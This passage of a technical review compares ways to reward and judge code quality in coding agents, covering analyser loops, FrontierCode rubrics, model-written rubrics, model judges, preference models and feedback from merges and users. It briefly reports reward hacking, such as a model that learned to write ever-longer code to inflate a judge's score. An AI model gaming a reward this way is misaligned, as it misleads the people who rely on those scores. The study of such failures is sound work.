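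| Model | Issues: single attempt | Best of four | Analyser loop | Judge: single attempt | Best of four | Analyser loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The loop roughly halved the issues that remained after sampling, but the judge preferred the sampled code on all four models, and a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, preferred it on three of them. The loop showed no clear gain on two benchmarks that attack the programs to test their security. It also showed none on cognitive complexity, where it did better on one model and worse on another. Human raters scored the loop's code 0.14 points lower than the sampled code, a difference within the margin of error.

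The judge rated the loop's code above code from a single attempt on three of the four models. The loop also tended to stop early, so it used fewer calls than sampling did. But it had a large lead only on the findings it was designed to remove.

Reinforcement learning did somewhat better. Kadam trained the two Gemma models with a reward for programs that passed their tests and had no issues flagged by the analyser, then drew four samples from each trained model. These had 6.3 and 6.7 fewer issues per thousand lines than four samples from the untrained models. The judge's score rose clearly for the smaller model, from 4.27 to 4.44, and hardly changed for the larger one. Human raters saw no clear difference. So a reward that combines tests with analysis need not make code look worse, but most of the improvement was again in the number of issues the analyser counted.

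Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, each meant to improve readability, speed or security. Only one technique beat best-of-n sampling on its main target by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce one or two such wins in 66 comparisons. Another 22 did clearly worse, and the differences for the remaining 43 were within the margin of error. The comparison put techniques that use a single call at a disadvantage, because best-of-n sampling used about four. But when Kadam matched the budgets more closely, the number of techniques that beat best-of-n sampling on every measure of their target rose only from 16 to 19, and that count ignores margins of error.

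### Measuring with a different instrument

Analyser findings can be a good guide to code quality until someone optimises for them. Across 440 programs that Kadam rated by hand, the ratings had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of maintainability issues, so code with fewer issues usually seemed better. The analyser loop cut the number of issues by more than 60% compared with a single attempt, but the ratings did not rise to match. Removing findings evidently doesn't give a program all the other qualities that programs with few findings usually have.

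A gain therefore needs to be checked with a measure that was not used in training. For example, of the 29 security techniques among the 66, 23 produced fewer detections than best-of-n sampling on a benchmark that searches code for insecure patterns. But only six scored higher than sampling on a benchmark that runs the programs to see whether they both work and resist attack.

Checking the results with another analyser may not be enough, because many tools share rules. Kadam's issue counts were only partly independent of the three tools that guided the loop, because they came from SonarQube, which also took in those tools' reports. A stronger check for REAL would be to have programmers later make the same change to programs from the trained and untrained models.

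## Rubrics and model judges

Analysers can't tell whether a fix is in the right place for a particular project. A language model can read the project and judge this, but its judgments must be consistent enough to train on and specific enough for somebody to check. A rubric helps by replacing the question "is this patch good?" with a weighted list of narrower criteria, such as whether the fix changes the shared delivery rule. Programs can check some criteria, and a model judge, a language model that scores code, can decide the rest. The judge may be an off-the-shelf model following written instructions, unlike a reward model trained on human preferences.

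### Criteria written by maintainers

In June 2026 the company Cognition introduced FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source developers built its 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are short, about a third the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, and come with the project's guidelines on testing and style. The developers wrote criteria on six axes:

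| Axis | Question | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests |
| Regression safety | Does it break anything else? | A command that must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Does it pass the project's build, lint and style checks? | A command that must finish without an error |
| Test correctness | Do the agent's own tests capture the desired behaviour? | The tests must fail on the old code |
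| Scope | Does it touch only what it needs to? | Limits on files, size and location |
| Code quality | Does it follow the project's conventions, and is it well designed and readable? | A model judge |

For the scope check, a maintainer can list the files that a patch may or may not change, cap the number of changed lines or files, and have a model check that a change stays within part of a file, such as one function. In the shop, a rule that only `shipping.py` and the tests may change would reject patch B, and so would a cap of ten changed lines. But a cap depends on the maintainer's idea of what the task involves. If the shop had the same `>` mistake in several other places, an agent that fixed them all might go over the limit.

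The check on agents' tests applies the rule that SWE-bench used for human tests. The test for an order of exactly 50 pounds fails on the shop's old code, so it counts. A test that checks that a 49-pound order costs 53 pounds passes on the old code, so it gives no evidence about the fix. The check is weaker for new features, because a test that calls a function missing from the old code will fail there whatever result it checks for. A test that always fails would also satisfy the check, so the tests must pass on the new code too.

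Hidden tests can reject good patches over details such as a function's name, as the pylint test for `get_annotation` did. FrontierCode addresses this with a tool called mutagent, which uses a language model to edit the tests or the application code so that they fit together. For pylint, the model could replace `get_annotation` in the test with the name the agent chose. The tests then run as usual. The grade therefore depends partly on the model's edits, and a bad edit could hide a real fault.

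Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed it, or a non-blocker, such as a point of style. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

A rubric's author tests it by acting as a lazy or dishonest programmer and trying to get a passing score with a bad solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the rubric wrongly rejects it, and four solutions of different quality, to check whether their scores spread out. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy, but they describe it in one place as a lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. The figure comes from Cognition's own analysis, and the launch post doesn't report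 a blind comparison of the rubric's verdicts with maintainers' decisions about the same patches.

### A warning split in two

One FrontierCode task shows how a rubric can catch a fault that tests can't. The project, written in C++, prints warnings from many places, and the agent has to route them all through a new function called `LOG_WARNING()`. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to standard error, the channel that programs use for problems. Some warnings run over several lines, which leaves two ways to write them:

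```cpp
// The whole message goes through the new function
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it with care.\n";

// Only the first line does
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `std::cerr` is standard error. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version and failed a blocker. If the project later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will put the first line in the file and leave the rest on the screen. Patch B has a similar fault, because a later change to the shared rule doesn't reach the copy at checkout.

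A maintainer would have good reason to object to the code, but could probably get it corrected with one comment. FrontierCode gives it a zero, the same score as a patch that does nothing, so we can't tell from a low score how much work a patch still needs.

### FrontierCode scores

Lu and colleagues reported results on three nested sets of tasks. They ran each model five times per task at every reasoning setting and reported the results from its best setting.

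| Model | Diamond (50 hardest tasks) | Main (100 hardest) | Extended (all 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. The choice of set makes a large difference to how capable a model looks. Because the sets are nested, the figures imply that Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks and Kimi K2.6 about 79%. (This is approximate, since a model's best reasoning setting may differ between sets.)

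Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. In version 1.1, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, a run scores zero if the agent used the internet to consult a source that contained the solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with results for eight models on both:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
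| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The lower scores on version 2.0 don't mean the models' code got worse. Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing a bug in a second place that the task description doesn't mention. Code that isn't thorough often behaves incorrectly, which a hidden test could catch. The overall score therefore can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from poor structure and how much from code that doesn't work.

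The standard may also be higher than the one human contributors had to meet. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and audits often found edge cases the merged code missed.

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own coding models, so it has an interest in how the benchmark ranks them. Its model SWE-2 came third of the eight on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0, so the benchmark doesn't look tuned to favour its maker. Another company runs its own implementation of version 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. But most outsiders can't examine the criteria, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data.

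### Criteria written by a model

At 40 hours per task, writing rubrics for the 5,545 tasks in Ye and colleagues' training run would take about 110 working years. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, gave the job to a language model:

1. An agent receives the issue and the old code. It searches the project for the relevant files, the code that calls them and the conventions they follow.
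2. It writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential).
3. A model judge reads the issue, the criteria and a patch, and marks each criterion as met or not. It can't run the code or look at the rest of the project.
4. The score is the weighted share of the criteria that the patch meets:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The criteria fall on four axes. File change covers whether the edits are small, local and sufficient. Spec alignment covers whether they do what the issue asks. Integrity covers damage such as weakened tests or sweeping renames. Runtime covers how the code should behave when it runs, as far as the judge can tell from reading it.

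A short rubric for the shop might look like this:

| Criterion | Axis | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order of exactly 50 pounds gets free delivery | Spec alignment | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Totals for all other orders stay the same | Runtime | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The fix corrects the comparison in `shipping_fee` | File change | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The patch doesn't add a second table of fees | Integrity | 2 | 1 | 0 |
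| The patch leaves unrelated lines alone | File change | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Patch A scores 12/12 = 1, and patch B scores 6/12 = 0.5. Most of the difference comes from the third and fourth criteria, which nobody could write without reading `shipping.py`. A model that had seen only the issue might leave them out, and patch B would then score 6/7 = 0.86, or 1 without the reformatting.

A weighted average can also give a broken patch the same reward as a working one. Suppose that another, tidier patch edits the right line but sets the threshold to 60 pounds by mistake, which overcharges customers. It fails both criteria about behaviour and meets the other three, so it scores 6/12, the same as the clumsy patch that works. FrontierCode avoids this by making correct behaviour a blocker.

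### Choosing among sixteen patches

Raghavendra and colleagues tested their rubrics by using them to choose between patches. Two models each made 16 attempts at all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, GPT-5 judged the patches, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring patch for each task passed the benchmark's tests. They compared rubrics with four other methods of selection:

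| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Model judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Both models did best with the rubric. Qwen3-Coder's results were 4.0 points higher with it than with a judge that had no rubric, a difference of 20 tasks out of 500. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria from the issue alone, without reading the project, the results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder.

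The results also depended on a strong model writing the rubrics. When Qwen3-Coder wrote them for its own patches, about 45% of the chosen patches passed, fewer than with the simple method of picking the patch most similar to the rest. A company training the strongest available model has no stronger one to write its rubrics, so it may gain less than these results suggest.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents, and judging a patch against it cost 0.3 cents. At those prices, scoring the 177,440 attempts in the training run described earlier would cost about $1,900, compared with the $2.4 million estimated for a reward based on follow-up tasks.

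Good tests could do a better job of choosing patches that pass tests. For maintainability, the more interesting patches are those that pass the tests but score badly on the rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues give an example from the charting library Matplotlib, which crashed when one part of the code passed an empty value to another. An agent's patch made the receiving code return a dummy box of zero size instead of fixing the cause. The patch passed every test but received a low rubric score.

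To find out how often such objections are useful, they took 100 tasks and examined patches that had passed the tests but scored below 0.7. They classed 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were of little use. Some demanded one particular solution, while others repeated another criterion or conflicted with the issue or the tests.

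GPT-5 both judged the patches and classified the objections, so it was partly checking its own work. It relied on the issue, the tests and the human patch, and no maintainer said whether the objections mattered. The 54% also includes missed edge cases, which better tests could have caught, so the share of objections that only a reader could have raised is probably smaller.

A useless criterion that every attempt at a task fails would do little harm in training, because it doesn't affect the advantages. A criterion that requires one particular solution is worse, because some attempts will meet it. Training would then push the agent towards the rubric writer's favourite design and away from others that a maintainer might like just as much.

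### Checking rubrics against tests

In a larger study, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores are meaningful measurements. They scored 7,291 patches that 15 systems had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric for each task, and GPT-5.4 judged the patches.

On 400 of the 500 tasks, some systems passed and others failed. If you pick one passing and one failing patch at random from the same task, the passing patch gets the higher rubric score 82.6% of the time, averaged over those 400 tasks and counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The rubric put every passing patch above every failing one on 27% of these tasks, but did no better than guessing on 9%. Of the failing patches, 17.9% scored at least as well as the average passing patch.

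This is good evidence that a model can often tell whether code works by reading it. It is much weaker evidence that a model can judge maintainability, because Gerek and colleagues, like Raghavendra and colleagues, checked the rubrics mainly against test results. A rubric that agreed with the tests on every patch would give patches A and B the same score, and its only advantage over the tests would be that it doesn't need to run the code. A rubric can measure what tests miss only where it disagrees with them, and test results can't show whether the rubric is right in those cases.

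Used alone, the criteria on the integrity axis ranked a passing patch above a failing one only 58.3% of the time, compared with 76% to 77% for each of the other axes. Gerek and colleagues point out that a patch can avoid needless renames and weakened tests without fixing the bug, so integrity may be measuring something real that is unrelated to passing. But a judge marking those criteria almost at random would produce a similar result.

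Gerek and colleagues also used test results to build the rubrics. They chose the rubric writer's instructions through an automatic search, with pass and fail labels as feedback. That favours instructions whose criteria agree with the tests, and could discard ones that find other faults. The search used 85 of the 500 tasks. Agreement with the tests was slightly higher on the remaining 415 (83.8%), so it doesn't come from memorising those 85, but this result doesn't show whether the rubrics find faults that the tests miss.

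Under one of the chosen instructions, the rubric writer may include only criteria that any correct solution could meet, and can't require a fix to go in a particular place unless the issue specifies it. This is a sensible guard against demanding one particular solution, which caused many of the useless objections in the earlier audit. But the shop's issue doesn't mention `shipping.py`, so the instruction would remove the third criterion from the shop's rubric and raise patch B's score from 0.5 to 0.67, even though its fix is badly placed.

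The human patches show that a low score is hard to interpret. They averaged 0.814 on their own rubrics, and 9.4% scored below 0.5, although maintainers had merged them all. They lost the most points on file change. The rubrics may have been too strict about where edits should go, the judge may have made mistakes, or the merged patches may have had real faults. Gerek and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations, and that they haven't shown that the scores measure anything beyond agreement with tests.

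Maintainers could settle the question by judging the same patches without seeing the rubric scores. METR's blind review collected this kind of judgement, and a useful rubric would predict which test-passing patches its maintainers rejected. Gerek and colleagues cite a study by Shi and others that comes closer to such a comparison. Developers revised each rubric and used it to rate patches, and the researchers compared a model judge's verdicts with the developers' consensus. However, the model that drafted the rubrics had seen the real fix, which an evaluator of new work would not have.

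### How judges go wrong

A model judge can misapply even a perfect rubric. Gerek and colleagues cite earlier studies of such mistakes. Zheng and others found that judges tend to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions. Jiang and others found that judges comparing two pieces of code may change their choice when the order is reversed. Scoring each patch separately removes the order effect but often produces ties.

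Judges' verdicts can also depend on how code looks. Crupi and others rewrote short functions without changing what they did, and even the strongest judge they tested changed some correct verdicts to wrong ones. These judges were only deciding whether the code was correct, so the rewrites should not have affected their verdicts. A judge of code quality should respond to some rewrites, such as those that make names clearer, but the same sensitivity to style may also lead it to mistake polish for good design.

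A judge's assessment also depends on what it is shown. Raghavendra and colleagues showed it only the final patch, because earlier work had found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a judge. Gerek and colleagues also hid the weights of the criteria. Neither judge could read the rest of the project, so each depended on the rubric for information about it. Without the comment in patch B saying that its fee table came from `shipping.py`, the judge could not identify the table as a copy unless one of the criteria mentioned the original.

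Judges are fairly consistent when the rubric stays the same. When Gerek and colleagues had 400 patches judged five times each, 4.8% of the individual verdicts varied. Giving the judge more time to reason raised this to 6.9% and changed the average score by more than 0.10 for 107 of the patches. It isn't clear which setting was more accurate.

Writing a new rubric for the same task caused about four times as much variation in scores as judging again with the same rubric. A patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to the next. A trainer should therefore score all attempts at a task against the same rubric, or differences between rubrics will look like differences between patches. But the agent is then rewarded for satisfying whatever that rubric happens to include.

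### Rubrics and judges in training

Raghavendra and colleagues did not train an agent with their rubrics. They list reward hacking and credit assignment among the problems such training would have to solve. Two other groups have used rubrics in training, though neither set out to improve maintainability.

In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent partly with a rubric that scores how well the agent checks its own work along the way. This gives the agent some guidance on tasks where every attempt gets the same test result. The trained agent solved 69.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but its training also used 107,000 recorded attempts by larger models, so the result doesn't show how much the rubric contributed.

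An agent that ran the exact-50 test before and after its edit should score well on this kind of rubric, whether it wrote patch A or patch B. Rewarding careful checking might also encourage the unnecessary checks that Luo and colleagues found in leading agents, unless the rubric penalises them.

The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge for web pages, which can run without errors and still look wrong. The first version scored the source code and screenshots against a checklist that averaged 25.9 items. Only 7.2% of the items were technical. The rest covered what a user would notice, such as whether the functions worked and how the page looked.

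The judge ranked eight models over 671 tasks much as people did. Its rank correlation with people's ratings implies that it put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons between two pages. Ties may account for some of the disagreement. A ranking averages over hundreds of tasks, so many of the judge's mistakes cancel out. Training depends on comparing attempts at the same task, so the agreement rate on individual comparisons is more relevant there.

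Training also exposed a way to game the judge. When the team used judges that looked only at code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code, because that raised its score. The team responded with a judge that uses the page:

1. A model reads the task and plans a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens.
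3. The judge scores the recording and the source code against the checklist.

With this judge as the reward, test scores were higher and the length of the code stayed stable. The team also used the judge to filter training examples. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus produced four pages for each task, and the team trained it further on the pages that passed. Its score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

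The interactive judge was harder to fool because much of its evidence came from running the page. This works for faults that show up in use, such as a broken menu. It would not help with the two ways of printing a warning, or with patches A and B, because the judge would have to rely on the code itself, and the model had learned to inflate that kind of evidence.

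## Learning from merged code, reviews and user feedback

A rubric is an attempt to predict what a maintainer would think of a patch. Training can also use records of what people did with code: which patch they merged, what they asked for in review, and whether they kept an agent's edits. The most direct way is to reward an agent for writing the same patch that people merged.

### Copying the merged patch

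Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters this way at Meta. The model received an issue and the contents of some relevant files, and wrote its edits. The reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the edits are in the wrong format} \\ \text{similarity to the merged patch} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool, computes the similarity. It finds the longest stretch that two texts have in common, then searches for more matches on either side of it. If $M$ characters match and the two texts have $T$ characters in total, the similarity is $2M/T$. Identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score 0.

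This reward can distinguish the shop's two patches. If the shop had merged patch A, an agent that wrote patch A would score 1. Patch B would score far lower because it adds different code to a different file. Reformatting unrelated lines would lower the score further. If the merged patch had 100 characters and an agent's patch contained all of them plus 900 unrelated ones, the similarity would be 200/1,100, or 0.18. The reward therefore favours the human author's choice of file, names, layout and scope without anyone having to write rules for them.

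It also penalises good patches that look different. Suppose we compare only the corrected line of the shop's delivery rule:

| Agent's line | Correct? | Similarity to `if total >= 50:` |
|---|---|---|
| `if total >= 50:` | Yes | 1.00 |
| `if 50 <= total:` | Yes | 0.60 |
| `if total >= 60:` | No | 0.93 |

If an agent's two attempts produced the last two lines, one each, the wrong fix would get an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1. Whole patches share more text, so their scores would be closer together, but the advantage formula rescales the difference, so the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

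Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may stop a model from exploring other solutions that work equally well. A stricter version, which gave 1 for an exact copy of the human patch and 0 for anything else, did worse. Its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training because the model almost never produced an exact copy.

Scoring code by similarity doesn't require running it, so Wei and colleagues could draw on about 11 million merged pull requests without setting up any of the projects. Because the score is graded, attempts also seldom tie, so the model can learn from a task even when every attempt would fail the tests.

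In February 2025 the trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for its size at the time. But it wrote 500 patches per task and used tests to help choose one. Given the right files and a single attempt, it solved 34.8%, while a version trained to imitate worked examples solved 29.6%.

Those results all come from tests, so they don't show whether the model's patches also had the scope and style of human ones. An earlier experiment suggests that models don't learn scope automatically. When the model saw only the files that the human had changed, it learned to edit every file it was given. Wei and colleagues then added relevant files that needed no change.

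The merged patch isn't always a good example to copy, either. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the patches that their own projects had merged. Where tests exist, Masud and colleagues recommend using similarity to the merged patch only as a supplement.

### Learning which version people prefer

A reward model avoids the need for a reference patch. It learns from examples to give any piece of code a score, usually from pairs in which people preferred one version to the other. If the preferred version gets a score of $r_1$ and the other $r_2$, the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the first is

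$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed preferences more likely.

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained a set of such models for code on what they describe as the largest open collection of code preferences. The collection has more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages, covering correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. Many pairs are the code before and after a GitHub commit, with the later version preferred. Several language models had to agree that each commit had a single clear purpose. The trained models can score code on one named criterion at a time.

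On readability and maintainability, the largest Themis model picked the preferred version in 87.59% of the test pairs, compared with 75.45% for the best earlier model, Athene-RM-70B, and 50% for guessing. In separate experiments, a medium-sized Themis model scored 62.34% on readability and maintainability when trained only on correctness pairs, and 86.06% when trained on the full mixture. Training a model to recognise working code evidently teaches it little about which code people find easier to maintain.

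The labels cover only part of maintainability. Of the 1,499 test pairs for this criterion, 1,371 are commits that improved code style. Paul and colleagues also used only commits that changed a single file. If a programmer cleaned up patch B by deleting the workaround in `checkout.py` and correcting the rule in `shipping.py`, the commit would change two files, so the pipeline would exclude it. Themis may therefore be good at judging names and tidiness, but it has had little data from which to learn where a fix belongs in a project.

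This criterion's test scores may also overstate how well it would judge an agent's code during training. The same process selected most of its training and test pairs, although they came from different repositories and years. An agent in training would produce code unlike anything in the commits in those pairs, and would learn to repeat whatever raised its score.

Paul and colleagues tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered to mislead a judge. The largest model chose the correct program in 81% to 83% of cases and the smallest in 50% to 53%. The largest model's result is encouraging, but it was still wrong about one time in five, and the experiment tested only correctness.

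Kadam, whose review runs to October 2026, found no well-documented study that used such a model as a reward in reinforcement learning and then measured readability and maintainability with independent instruments, and none appears to have come out since. Themis could be a useful reward, but its accuracy on pairs of finished code isn't enough to show that.

### What review comments contain

A review comment gives more information than a preference. "Please fix this in `shipping.py`" identifies the fault in patch B and how to repair it, while a preference shows only that another version was better. But *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) cites recent studies in which human comments were often unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, gave the author nothing to act on, or missed faults. It therefore doesn't grade automatic reviewers by how closely their comments resemble human ones.

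Training on review comments also requires converting them into a numerical reward. *Sphinx* (2026), which trains models to review pull requests, scores each review against a checklist derived from the code changes. A longer review is likely to cover more items, so the reward includes a penalty for length. This teaches a model to write reviews. Developers would still have to show that rewarding a coding agent for satisfying the trained reviewer improves the agent's code.

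### Predicting merges

Merge decisions are easier to turn into labels, but they contain less information. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can learn from these decisions. They divided 38,241 conversations between people and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it has finished.

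They tried two labels:

- **Merge.** Every segment that contributed to a pull request gets 1 if the project merged it and 0 if not, even if someone later replaced that segment's code.
- **Code survival.** Each segment gets the share of its added or changed lines that remain in the final merged version. If an agent wrote 100 lines and 80 remained, the score is 0.8.

Suppose an agent submits patch B, and a reviewer merges it only after the fix is moved to `shipping.py`. The merge label is 1, but the survival label is 0 because none of the workaround survives. Survival is the better label here. If the shop merges patch B without reading it, both labels are 1. Neither label changes if somebody has to rewrite the code a year later, because survival counts only the lines that last until the merge.

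Only 6% of the segments had a merge label and 4% a survival label. To use the unlabeled segments too, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model mark every segment for 24 features, such as misunderstanding the request, testing too little or doing more than the user asked. They then trained a small model, which they call a critic, to predict the outcome, with or without these features as extra training labels.

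The table shows how well the critics predicted outcomes in segments they had not seen. Each figure is the chance that the critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the critic learned from | Merge | Code survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test results only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

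Wang and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that survival is the better training label. They compare its score of 0.69 with 0.58 for the other label, but 0.69 was the best of three ways of training on survival with the extra features, and the other two scored 0.51 and 0.54. Without those features, the two labels did equally well. A critic that scores 0.69 would still put about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

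A weak predictor can still be useful for choosing training examples. Wang and colleagues trained an open coding model separately on three equally large sets of segments and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 46.6% of the tasks before this training and 46.2% after training on random segments. Training on segments chosen by the critic raised the score to 47.8%, and training on segments whose code had survived completely raised it to 50.4%. Choosing segments by recorded outcomes therefore helped considerably more than choosing them by the critic's predictions, which gained only six tasks out of 500 over the original model. Again, the comparison used tests, so it doesn't show whether the code became easier to maintain.

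### Verifiers that learn from tests

The first row of the table suggests that a critic trained on test results learns little about what code people keep. But that critic was trained only on benchmark tasks, so it may have done poorly because real conversations were unfamiliar. It also did worse than random choice at picking successful attempts on SWE-bench. Even a critic that predicted test results very accurately, though, would miss what the tests miss.

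In *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026), a verifier reads the record of an agent's attempt, explains what went right or wrong, and gives a verdict of yes or no. During reinforcement learning, it gets +1 if the verdict agrees with the unit tests and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it rejects patch B because the fix belongs in the shared rule, which is the objection a maintainer would make. Patch B passes the tests, so the verifier gets −1, and training discourages it from raising that objection.

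The finished verifier's predictions matched the test results on 78% of 43,445 attempts, up from 57% for the original model and 66% after an earlier stage of training on worked explanations. About 66% of the attempts had passed, so predicting a pass every time would have been as accurate as the verifier was at that earlier stage. The final version correctly classified 85% of the successes but only 64% of the failures, so using it as a reward would mean rewarding more than a third of the broken patches.

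Hu and Chong leave its use as a training reward to future work. It could help where nobody can run a project's tests. Like a rubric that always agrees with the tests, though, it could not add a preference for maintainable code.

### Feedback during a conversation

People who work with a coding agent react to its output long before a merge, by rejecting an edit, asking for a correction or moving on to the next task. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment with 125,528 records of senior engineers at the company using a coding assistant in their daily work.

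A language model read each user's reply and labelled the assistant's preceding work as positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote words from the reply as evidence, and choose neutral when the signal was unclear. It also noted whether the user's criticism was fair. This produced 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users rarely praise an assistant that has done what they asked, and usually give it the next task instead.

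The team chose not to build a reward model from these labels. They argue that such a model would reduce users' varied intentions to a fixed approximation, which a stronger agent would learn to exploit. Instead, they trained the assistant directly on the conversations and compared three methods:

1. Supervised fine-tuning imitates all the assistant's responses equally.
2. Reweighted fine-tuning also imitates all of them, but gives positive responses a weight of 1.2, neutral ones 1.0 and negative ones 0.8.
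3. Span-KTO imitates the neutral responses, makes the positive ones more likely and makes the negative ones less likely.

For the third method, training software measures how far the model has moved towards or away from a response $S$:

$$\rho(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \left[\log \pi(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability that the model now gives to each token $y_t$ of the response, given the preceding text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$ is the probability it gave before training. Training raises $\rho$ for positive responses and lowers it for negative ones. The updates shrink as $\rho$ gets far from a running average, which limits the effect of any one response.

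Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. Compared with plain imitation of the same conversations, it raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, on SWE-bench Multilingual by 7.8 points, and on Aone-bench, the company's own set of engineering tasks, from 14.8% to 28.1%. On an instruction-following benchmark, reweighting scored 67.0%, almost as high as Span-KTO's 67.4%.

Giving negative responses a weight of zero, which removes them from training, lowered the average score across three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 37.2%. Those responses presumably contained a good deal of competent work, since an engineer may reject a long piece of work because of one mistake.

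These are substantial gains in completing tasks, but the team didn't measure maintainability, and most of the complaints were about other things. Execution errors accounted for 56.6% of the negative labels and misunderstandings for 21.1%, leaving 22.3% for all other complaints.

If the engineer read the code and asked for the fix to go into `shipping.py`, the label for patch B would be negative, and training would make the workaround less likely. If the engineer saw the correct total and moved on, the label would probably be neutral, and the model would learn to imitate patch B.

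### Training on live users

Cursor, the company behind the AI code editor, uses its customers' reactions to update models while they are in service. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward given by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

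$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

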